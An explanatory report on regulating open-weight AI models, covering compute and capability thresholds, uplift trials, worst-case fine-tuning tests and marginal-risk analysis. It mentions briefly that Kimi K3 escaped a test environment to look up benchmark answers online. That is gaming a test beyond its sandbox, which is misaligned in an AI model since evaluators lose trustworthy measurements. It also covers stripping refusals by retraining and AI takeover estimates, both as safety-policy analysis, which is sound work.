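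Letting a model work longer doesn't help with every task. AISI saw the largest gains in areas such as code and mathematics, where a model can check its own answers. On a set of healthcare questions, every model stopped improving within its normal budget. The user also pays for the extra computation each time. Ord thinks high running costs could make open-weight models less useful and therefore less dangerous, though an attacker who needs only one success can spend heavily on a single task.

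An agent's performance also depends on its harness, the program that gives the model tools, runs its commands and determines when to stop. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's own. On an older programming leaderboard, *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) found that a model's best and worst harness were typically 15.6 percentage points apart. Some of that gap is noise, because repeat entries of the same model and harness typically differed by 5.4 points. The effect may also be smaller for some recent models. When *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three open-weight models in three harnesses, the main difference was in the number of tokens used. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one harness and 2.6 million in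 another.

Fine-tuning changes the weights, but it usually uses so little compute that it barely affects the total. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed ways of improving a model after its main training, including fine-tuning, tools and better prompts. Most helped as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, and some as much as a 20-fold one. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training. If a developer uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and fine-tuning adds 1%, the total is still below the EU's higher threshold. California's rule of counting later fine-tuning therefore makes little difference in most cases.

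Anyone can fine-tune a published model. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) describes LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model. On GPT-3, LoRA cut the number of trained parameters about 10,000-fold with no apparent loss of performance. Chan and colleagues expect cheaper fine-tuning to help attackers more than defenders overall, though they acknowledge substantial uncertainty.

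### Small models that do one harmful thing

Some harmful models are well below the parameter threshold in Biden's order. The clearest case is the image generators that people use to make sexual abuse images. NTIA cites them in arguing against restrictions that are not carefully scoped. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), an issue brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), similarly calls licensing for compute-intensive models "mismatched" to this harm, because image models take far less computation to train.

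The Stanford brief also found that evidence for many other dangers of open models was quite limited in 2023, but people had already documented this one. The proposed size rules would therefore have missed one of the best-established harms.

Lowering the threshold would not solve this. The smallest version of Stable Diffusion 3 has 800 million parameters, so a threshold low enough to include it would also include the full version of GPT-2, which OpenAI published in 2019. A separate threshold for image models would also cover harmless ones, because a model that makes abuse images need not be larger than one that makes landscapes. Stanford HAI suggests that some measures would work better if applied after a model has left its developer.

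### Size as a first filter

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, concludes that current compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Hooker, who then headed the research laboratory Cohere For AI, notes that neither the American nor the European rules included a justification for their particular numbers, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Small models also often beat large ones. Cohere's Aya 23 8B has only 4.5% as many parameters as BLOOM, an older open model, but easily outperforms it. Hooker recommends a threshold that moves each year to a set percentile of the models released, and an index that combines several measures of performance instead of relying on compute alone.

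Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is a crude proxy for risk and that efficiency gains weaken it, but they defend using a threshold as a first filter for deciding which developers must notify the government and test their models. The test results then help determine which precautions are necessary. They accept that capability is a better guide to risk, but prefer compute for this first step because a developer knows it before training and a cloud provider can check it. Compute is also fairly hard to game, because a developer who cuts it to stay below the threshold will usually get a weaker model. They argue that Hooker misrepresents the existing rules, which mostly use compute in this limited way. They leave small specialised models partly to other laws.

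Mertens and colleagues' results support this defence for the most advanced models. They attribute 80–90% of the performance of leading models to training compute, compared with 32% of the variation across all 809 models. A compute filter should therefore be fairly good at catching a model that surpasses everything before it. But their data end in March 2025, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a later counterexample in GPT-5, which outperforms GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks even though OpenAI probably used less compute to train it.

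The filter is weaker for decisions about publishing weights. Suppose a company trains a model with slightly more than 10^25 FLOP, finds that it can help people make weapons, and keeps the weights private. By the sixfold estimate, another developer could reach the same ability two years later with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. The filter would not require that developer to test its model before publishing the weights, even though it would be the first model with this ability that anyone could download.

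Lawmakers would have to keep lowering the threshold to catch it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that they must, and that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if a single consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Well before that, a falling threshold would cover universities and small companies, which Heim and Koessler count as a reason to raise it. Hooker's percentile could make the problem worse if regulators applied it to compute alone, because the threshold would rise as typical training runs grew.

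The European Commission can designate models below the threshold, which partly solves the problem because designation does not depend on size. But somebody has to notice the model's ability first, and if that happens after the developer has published the weights, designation cannot undo the release.

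## Capability as the test: thresholds and how they are measured

A capability test can catch a small model that a compute threshold would miss. To use one, a developer has to decide how much dangerous ability is too much and then find out whether its model reaches that level. Both steps take far more judgement than counting parameters.

### How developers word their thresholds

Most large developers set their thresholds in their safety frameworks, along with the precautions each one triggers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company must have adequate safeguards in place before it deploys a model that reaches High, and also during development if a model reaches Critical.

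The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reproduces the High thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant subject. "Counterfactual" means that the threshold concerns uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model than without it. OpenAI's baseline is what novices could do with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT.

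OpenAI's cyber thresholds focus on automation. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of software flaws that matter in practice. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches the much higher Critical threshold if it can, with no human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal.

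Words such as "meaningful" and "reasonably" could lead two careful testers to different verdicts on the same model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticises the High cyber threshold as vague and notes that AI could make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework, but the company was still applying the existing thresholds in September.

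Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar biology threshold in 2025. It covered models that could "significantly help" people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher threshold concerns novel weapons. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached the lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons.

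Google DeepMind and Meta defined their thresholds in terms of harm. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the first biology level if it gave people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale, and the first cyber level was similar. In its Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, Meta named specific disasters, such as people of low or moderate skill obtaining known biological weapons, or an automated break-in to a well-defended company network. Meta rated a model High risk if it gave significant uplift towards one of these disasters, and Critical if it would uniquely enable one.

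Meta's text set the clearest rule for publication. The company would not release a High-risk model until it had reduced the risk, and would stop developing a Critical one. The other three companies respond to their thresholds mainly by adding safeguards, which is why Anthropic can offer Opus 5.5 to the public as a hosted model. Filters and monitoring don't come with the weights, so a company could publish the weights of a model above one of these thresholds only if something in them stopped the model from giving dangerous help. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also call for stronger protection of the weights against theft, which would be pointless if anyone could download them.

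### From exam questions to laboratory trials

Knowledge tests are the cheapest way to check a model against a threshold. Testers put questions to the model and mark its answers. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* that leading models outperform experts on tests of biological knowledge and experimental troubleshooting.

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes a demanding test that OpenAI built from 52 laboratory procedures. Biologists wrote down procedures they had used themselves and that did not appear online, then described what would happen if someone got a step wrong. The model has to work out the mistake. Twelve other experts with doctorates also took the test, and OpenAI compares the model's score with one near the top of their range.

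A high score shows that the model has the knowledge but not that a novice could use it. Novices may not know what to ask, and they may follow a wrong answer that an expert would have caught.

In a task test, the model does the work itself. This suits hacking, which happens entirely on computers. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for example, the model must break into a deliberately flawed program and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts its short hacking tasks into four levels of difficulty, from those a technical person with little security knowledge could manage to those that normally require an expert. It also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model must plan and complete a long attack.

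Wallace and colleagues regard a poor result on such tests as strong evidence that a model lacks key skills, but they don't take a good result as proof that it has reached the High threshold, partly because real company networks are more complicated than simulated ones. A model can also get a good result by cheating. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, escaped from a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). OpenAI's testers blocked websites that contained solutions to their exercises.

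In expert red-teaming, specialists such as virologists or professional hackers try to get dangerous help from the model and judge whether its advice would work. Because they aren't limited to a fixed list of questions, they can follow up on a surprising answer and look for abilities that nobody thought to test for. However, the results depend on who takes part and are hard to repeat. An expert may also get more out of the model than a novice would, by asking better questions and correcting its mistakes. OpenAI used expert assessments alongside test scores when it judged its hosted model Astra in August 2026.

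An uplift trial comes closest to measuring what a biology threshold describes. Researchers give the model to one group of people but not to another, then compare how well the two groups do. Such trials are slow and expensive, and those involving real laboratory work were small or short until Hong and colleagues ran theirs.

### What 153 novices achieved

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience from around Boston, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants came to a laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters turned off.

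Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They tried to produce a harmless virus that researchers use to carry genes into cells. They received safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could repeat a task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

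The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other results favoured AI. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues split the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Participants had more trouble assembling DNA, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because people learn manual skills more easily by watching someone else.

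So few people finished the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Before it began, Hong and colleagues assumed that 18.8% of participants would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. In the internet group, 5 of the 76 participants (6.6%) succeeded. The team later calculated that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which here means a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%.

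The researchers also combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 (AI makes success less likely) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it suggests that very large uplift was unlikely with the models of that time.

The control group had the internet but no chatbots, which is close to the baseline in OpenAI's biology threshold. But the trial can't show whether those models had reached High, because the threshold doesn't specify whether making success 1.4 times as likely would count as "meaningful" or whether it would have to be three times as likely. A small improvement might help a group that could already nearly succeed a lot, while even a large one may make no difference to somebody who lacks the materials.

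The trial also tested models that are now more than a year old, used by people with four hours of training in how to use them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. About 40% of the AI group never showed a model a picture of their work, and a determined attacker might learn to use the tools better. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do.

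### Testing the model an attacker could make

Users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, so its developer has to test it without them. According to Wallace and colleagues, developers of earlier open models instead tried to estimate harm by reporting how often the model refused unsafe requests, a measure that applies only to the published version.

Retraining can greatly change a model's score on a test of dangerous capabilities. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model has to write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. The published, safety-trained version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, so testing that version alone would have made the model look harmless. After OpenAI retrained it to comply and improved its knowledge of biology, it scored above human experts.

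This retraining was part of a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which a developer makes its own model as dangerous as possible to see what an attacker could get from the weights. Wallace and colleagues ran the test on gpt-oss-120b before OpenAI published it in August 2025. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, specialised data and at least $1 million for computing, but without the means to train such a model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using OpenAI's best training methods.

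They tested two areas, biology and cybersecurity. They left out AI's ability to improve itself because they thought the model was far from High in that area and that a little more training would not change this. In both areas they removed the model's refusals, which hardly affected its general ability. For biology they also trained the model to search the web and answer specialist questions. For cybersecurity they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises.

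They compared the results with those of OpenAI's hosted model o3 and three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. For biology, they used a version of o3 that does not refuse requests, to approximate what someone could get by tricking the public version.

In biology, the retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse than o3 on the rest. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It was generally better than the other open models, though often only slightly. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests. On these, the retrained model did about as well as o3 and 3–5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web search.

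Retraining improved the hacking results very little. The retrained model did slightly better on professional-level exercises, but the gain was within the margin of error and the model still scored below o3. No model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly and giving up on promising approaches. More training on hacking did not fix these. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional exercise to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably couldn't.

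OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both areas. The retrained gpt-oss was weaker than o3 overall, so Wallace and colleagues inferred that it was probably below High too. They also concluded that the release would add little to what people could do with existing open models. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

That inference depends on the judgement about o3 being right. A month earlier, OpenAI had treated another hosted model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so the threshold was not far away. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, saw perhaps a 35% chance that o3 could substantially help people make weapons if they used its full capabilities. If Greenblatt was right to be unsure, a model slightly weaker than o3 was not clearly safe either.

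The comparison with open models has a different weakness, because Wallace and colleagues retrained only gpt-oss. They therefore compared the most dangerous version they produced with ordinary versions of the other models. This overstates the danger of gpt-oss relative to its rivals, which is a reasonable way to err before a release. But their training data were limited and they gave the model fairly simple tools, so a real attacker might have made it more dangerous.

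A result like this can also become outdated quickly. GPT-5, released in the same week as gpt-oss, scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, three months later. These are hosted models, so the rise does not mean gpt-oss had become more dangerous. But a developer planning another open release at the end of 2025 could not have relied on the earlier finding that OpenAI's models were well below High in hacking.

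### Publishing a model above the biology threshold

The frameworks treat a threshold as the point where a model becomes too dangerous without safeguards. Greenblatt examined that assumption in 2025, after Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's biology threshold. He asked what would happen if companies published the weights of models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons.

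Greenblatt estimated that publishing such models would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation, compared with keeping them hosted behind good safeguards. This figure is an average over possible outcomes. In most years the models might kill nobody, but they would slightly raise the chance of a pandemic that killed millions. He assumed that COVID-19 killed about 30 million people and that publication would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, and 100,000 requires an increase of about 0.33 points. He regards the estimate as very uncertain because it depends on how many reasonably competent people want to commit such an attack.

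Greenblatt estimated the damage at $1 million to $10 million per death, which comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. He doubted that ordinary benefits, such as cheaper products and more competition, could be worth that much. On these grounds alone, publishing such a model would be unacceptable.

However, he thought there was roughly a 30% chance that AI systems would eventually take control from humans, and he expected AI to kill about 20% of humanity, averaged over the possible outcomes. Open weights could reduce that danger by letting researchers outside the companies study capable models in detail and by making the public more aware of what AI can do. He concluded that publishing models just above the biology threshold was probably good on net. He still would not campaign for it, because the deaths would be likely and the benefit uncertain. But he thought that people mainly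 worried about losing control of AI should not campaign against it.

This conclusion depends on the size of the larger risk. Twenty percent of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion, which is 16,000 times Greenblatt's estimate of yearly deaths from publication. If a year of open access reduced the larger risk by more than one part in 16,000, it would prevent more deaths than it caused. But nobody can measure an effect that small or even be sure of its direction. Greenblatt acknowledges that open weights could also increase the risk by helping outsiders build more powerful systems, in which case the same arithmetic would count heavily against publication.

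Critics also questioned how much publishing models helps research. One replied to Greenblatt that safety researchers had made little use of DeepSeek's largest open models and mostly worked with models of 8 billion to 32 billion parameters. If so, companies could provide most of the benefit by publishing small models and keeping the most capable ones private. Greenblatt agrees that the case for publication would weaken if companies gave outside researchers better access to their hosted models.

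He would tolerate a company publishing such a model only if it had tested the model properly and made serious efforts to reduce the danger. At a minimum, he would expect the company to remove virology from the training data and argue publicly for better screening of orders for synthetic DNA.

He also names higher levels of ability at which publication would probably do more harm than good, such as when a model could speed up AI research by perhaps half, survive and copy itself without human help, or substantially speed up the development of new biological weapons. He therefore still relies on capability thresholds, but his threshold for withholding a model is higher than the companies' thresholds for safeguards.

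### Restricting access after a worrying result

In April 2026, Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview out of general release, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their software. Ding and Anderson note that other American companies have also restricted their most capable hacking models.

Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much the model helped with finding them in practice. Anthropic's restriction on the model gave defenders a head start in case the danger was as large as the company feared. It also had smaller downsides than a permanent ban would have had, because Anthropic could relax it later. In June, the company launched Claude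 Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its model Astra had reached the Critical cyber threshold. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, began monitoring the model's actions during training and testing, and planned outside tests. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. It then released the model to the public with stronger safeguards.

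A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can give defenders a head start, but the only protection that lasts after publication is weakening the model's dangerous ability.

### Removing hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the company's October 2026 model as Kimi K3 with much more training. Both models have about 2.8 trillion parameters, so a parameter threshold would treat them alike.

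During this extra training, the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws rose steadily. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot found two causes: security material in the general training data, and security exercises among the tasks the model learned by trial and error. Moonshot removed both from the version it intended to publish and kept the general programming material. It also trained a version without these cuts, which allowed a direct comparison.

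Moonshot's test gives a model the source code of software with a recently disclosed flaw, along with a short hint. The model has three attempts to produce a working attack. Kimi K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks. The uncut version of K3.1 Pro solved 90.5%, and the published version solved 81%.

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But K3.1 Pro kept most of its improvement over K3. Its score rose by 47.7 points, about five-sixths of the 57.2 points it would have gained without the cuts. Moonshot attributes the remaining gain to better programming data in general. Colville concludes in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that filtering slows the growth of hacking ability but doesn't stop it while a model's programming keeps improving.

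OpenAI had found something similar in biology. It roughly halved the text from several biology datasets used to train gpt-oss, but the model did about as well on biology tests as would be expected from o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability trained without those cuts. Halving a dataset still leaves plenty to learn from, so this is weak evidence that removing dangerous knowledge completely wouldn't work. Hacking is probably harder to remove than virology, because finding and fixing a mistake in a program takes largely the same skills as exploiting it, whereas a programmer doesn't need to know how to grow a virus.

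According to Colville, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked the published model above every other open-weight model in cybersecurity and found that it refused none of the questions on safety grounds. Its predecessor, K3, had looked much less worrying. In July, Shen (2026) reported in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that K3 scored 32.2% in a British and American study, compared with an average of 76.2% for leading American models.

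The table compares K3.1 Pro with other models on three tests of exploiting software flaws. GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash are rival open models. The scores come from IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report on the publication of K3.1 Pro's weights.

| Test | Kimi K3.1 Pro | GLM-5.3 | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
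| ExploitBench | 74.7 | 54.4 | – | 91.0 | 100 |
| ExploitGym | 20.7 | 15.0 | – | 34.5 | 42.4 |
| Moonshot's internal test | 81.0 | 57.1 | 85.7 | – | – |

K3.1 Pro trails the two hosted models on both tests that include them, which supports Moonshot's justification for publishing it. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the company said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It also argued that open access would help organisations check old software that nobody else inspects.

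Staying behind the leading models is not the same as staying below a fixed threshold. Moonshot reduced its model's hacking ability but did not commit to keeping the weights private if the model scored above a set level. If the model had scored 60% before the reduction, the same 9.5-point cut would have brought it to 50.5%, and the published model would have been far less dangerous. A developer that promises only to reduce an ability can therefore keep its promise with every release while each published model is better at hacking than the one before.

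It is also hard to tell whether K3.1 Pro has reached a threshold such as OpenAI's High. One way to reach that threshold is to automate both finding and exploiting important flaws. Moonshot's test gives the model a hint about a known flaw, so it mainly measures exploitation. Scores also vary widely with the difficulty of the test, from 81% on Moonshot's to 20.7% on ExploitGym. A developer would have to decide which test represents the threshold before using a score to determine whether the model had crossed it.

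The 81% applies to the model as Moonshot published it, but someone with suitable data and computing power could try to restore what Moonshot removed. The 90.5% score suggests roughly what they might achieve, though a specialist who deliberately trained the model for hacking could perhaps go further. Most amateurs couldn't do this because the model is too large. Its weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, according to IT之家. To judge the release by the standard OpenAI used for gpt-oss, Moonshot would have to retrain the model for hacking and compare that version, not the published one, with a threshold.

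## Marginal risk: what a release adds

OpenAI was estimating what publication would add to abilities people already had when it compared its retrained gpt-oss with other open models, which Zhang notes performed comparably on biology. Such an estimate can differ from the result of a capability test. A model above a capability threshold may add little danger if attackers can already download something as good, while one far below every threshold can add a lot, as the first freely available image generators did.

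Researchers call this added danger marginal risk and define it as a difference:

marginal risk = R(with the release) − R(baseline)

Here R is the expected harm over some period, such as a year, based on how likely and how severe each kind of harm would be. The baseline is a stated situation without the release, such as a world with no AI or one with only the models already public. The choice of baseline can change the answer completely, but developers don't consistently say which one they use, according to *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*.

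### Why a difference can be easier to estimate

Nobody can estimate the total risk from a model with much confidence. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that past incidents provide little data and that the worst outcomes are rare. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about attackers and society's weak points.

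A comparison can still be meaningful when the absolute probabilities are uncertain, as Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, argue. Some simple algebra shows why. Suppose people make N serious attempts at some kind of attack each year, each attempt succeeds with probability p, and a success does harm H on average. The yearly risk is then N × p × H. If a release changes only the chance of success, from p₀ to p₁, then

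marginal risk = N × H × (p₁ − p₀)

An uplift trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran with 153 novices estimates the part in brackets directly, without needing the number of attackers. If a model doesn't change the chance of success, the marginal risk is zero whatever the values of N and H. Dangers that the release doesn't affect cancel out in the subtraction.

Estimating the added harm in deaths or dollars still requires N and H. Suppose a release raises the chance of success from 1% to 2%, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people on average. The release adds 10 expected deaths a year if there is one attempt every ten years, and 1,000 if there are ten attempts a year. A release may also raise N by tempting people who would not otherwise have tried, or raise H by making attacks more destructive, and a trial with volunteers can't measure either effect.

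Subtracting the baseline doesn't help with some risks. Koessler and colleagues distinguish risks that AI makes worse, such as cyberattacks, from risks that AI creates, such as a system escaping human control. In a world without AI, the baseline for the second kind is zero, so the analyst still has to estimate the total risk.

### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues based their framework on threat modelling, the method that computer security specialists use to work out who might attack a system and how. They apply it to one kind of misuse at a time:

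1. Identify the threat. The analyst describes how someone would carry out the misuse, who that would be and what resources they would have. A lone hacker and a state agency use different methods.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. People sent scam emails and spread disinformation long before AI could write either.
3. Describe the existing defences. These include technical measures such as spam filters and legal ones such as criminal penalties.
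4. Look for evidence of added risk. An open model that repeats what is on Wikipedia adds nothing, and a scam email written by AI still has to get past the same filters as one written by a person.
5. Judge how easily society could defend itself against the new risk. Defenders can change their methods, and open models may help them do it.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how fast models will improve or how cheap they will become to run.

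Kapoor and colleagues think the framework helps explain why researchers have disagreed sharply about open models. Studies covered different steps of the framework and made different assumptions. Some researchers reported that open models give accurate information about viruses that could cause pandemics, while others pointed out that the same information is on the internet. Both can be true, but an analyst who doesn't check what is already online will count all of that information as added risk.

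The same care applies to comparisons with a hosted model. Its safeguards can fail too, so an analyst has to check how well they work.

### Software flaws and intimate images

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases in early 2024. One was automated vulnerability detection, the use of software to find security flaws in other software. The other was non-consensual intimate imagery, pictures of a real person altered to be sexually explicit.

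| Step | Automated vulnerability detection | Non-consensual intimate imagery |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Hackers, small groups or states search for flaws to exploit | Individuals or online groups target people they know or public figures |
| Existing risk | Attackers already have automatic tools, some of them free, and need to find only one flaw | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping programs, and one bot on the messaging app Telegram had made over 100,000 images |
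| Existing defences | Layered security, defenders' own scans and rewards for reporting flaws | Social media companies can remove images, and a non-profit coordinates the removal of known ones |
| Evidence of added risk | No known case of malicious users succeeding with open models | Vast numbers of images, many real victims and a new ability to depict a chosen person |
| Ease of new defence | Defenders can use the same models and have better access to their own systems | Keeping the models from people is generally not feasible, but action against specially tailored models and against distribution is |
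| Assumptions | Defenders keep getting the best tools and invest in using them, and better models don't upset the balance | People will go on misusing models that are already public, and some will share images through encrypted or anonymous channels |
| Added risk | Low | Considerable |

The two results differ mainly because a hosted model's safeguards achieve more in one case than in the other. Kapoor and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Meta's open Llama 2 code containing a recently disclosed flaw, and both found it. The developer of a hosted model could in theory block such requests, but programmers checking their own code make the same requests as attackers. Monitoring therefore offered limited protection, so little was lost by publishing the model.

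Developers of hosted image models, by contrast, can enforce rules against sexual images of real people, but anyone with an open model can easily get around them. A user can also fine-tune an open model on photographs of one person and share the resulting model with people who have no technical skill. By 2023, victims of such images already included schoolgirls in a Spanish town.

A high marginal risk does not necessarily mean that developers should withhold the next model. Many image generators run on an iPhone or a MacBook, and the existing ones will remain available whatever future developers do. Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend acting against models tailored for this abuse and against the distribution of the images. Their analysis covers open image models as a group, so it is a better guide to where society should intervene than to whether one more release would make things worse.

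### How the models of 2026 changed the cyber case

The low rating for vulnerability detection soon became outdated. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI and software flaws up to early November 2026. In 2024, language models mostly carried out single steps inside procedures that people had designed. By April 2026, an agent running on the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 was finding and confirming flaws without human help, and Chrome's developers verified some of them. In October, 94.5% of the flaws that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro reported in one piece of working software were real, which is about the same rate as a human expert's.

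Open models still trail far behind closed ones on some targets. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), the best closed model found 116 different flaws in the core of Windows, while three open-weight models found between 13 and 19 each. But one of the three, DeepSeek's model, cost about $11 per flaw. A cheap model that finds fewer flaws may be good enough for an attacker who needs only one.

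Models can now also write working attacks. Lbath and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, built a complete attack on a browser component in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Claude Mythos Preview. Z.ai was concerned enough to hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

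Compared with hosted models, publishing a model now adds more risk than it did in 2024. At that time, anyone could get the same help from ChatGPT as from Llama 2. In 2026, a person who downloads GLM-5.3 gets an ability similar to Mythos Preview's without the restrictions that Anthropic placed on that model.

Lbath and colleagues also looked for signs of harm. Public databases recorded 89,749 newly disclosed software flaws between January and October 2026, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. Fewer than 3% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, but most name no tool at all, so AI's share of the increase is unknown. Attacks have not sped up noticeably. Among flaws that a US government agency lists as exploited within 90 days of disclosure, the median time to listing has been between two and five days every year since 2022.

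Attackers have used AI agents in some incidents, but nobody has attributed a measurable share of break-ins to them. In June 2026, researchers quoted in Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) thought many of the AI-written attacks they had seen were still poor. Lbath and colleagues see two explanations for the steady figures. Defenders may be coping with a larger number of serious flaws, or attackers may not yet be using the models widely or in ways public records capture.

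Defenders are also in a weaker position than the 2024 analysis assumed. Three software companies that scanned their own code with AI released fixes at many times their earlier rate. But outside maintainers who were sent large batches of reports fixed only 5–26% of them. Having the same tools as attackers helps an organisation that can repair its own software much more than one that already has a backlog.

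Kapoor and colleagues' evidence that open models had given attackers little new ability is therefore out of date. Their conclusion that the added harm was low still fits the public record, but that record is weak reassurance about the newest models, because the attack figures cover flaws disclosed up to mid-July and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August.

### What seven earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues also picked one study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked which of the six steps it covered. Only one study covered all six steps.

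| Misuse | Evidence of added risk | Some of what was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Scam emails tailored to the recipient | None | Whether existing email and computer protections would stop them |
| Cyberattacks | None | Who the attackers are and how common such attacks already are |
| Disinformation | None | Whether cheaper propaganda persuades more people |
| Biological weapons | None | A comparison with what people can find on the internet |
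| Scams using cloned voices | Partial | A direct comparison with closed models and other technology |
| Non-consensual intimate imagery | Partial | A comparison with closed models and Photoshop |
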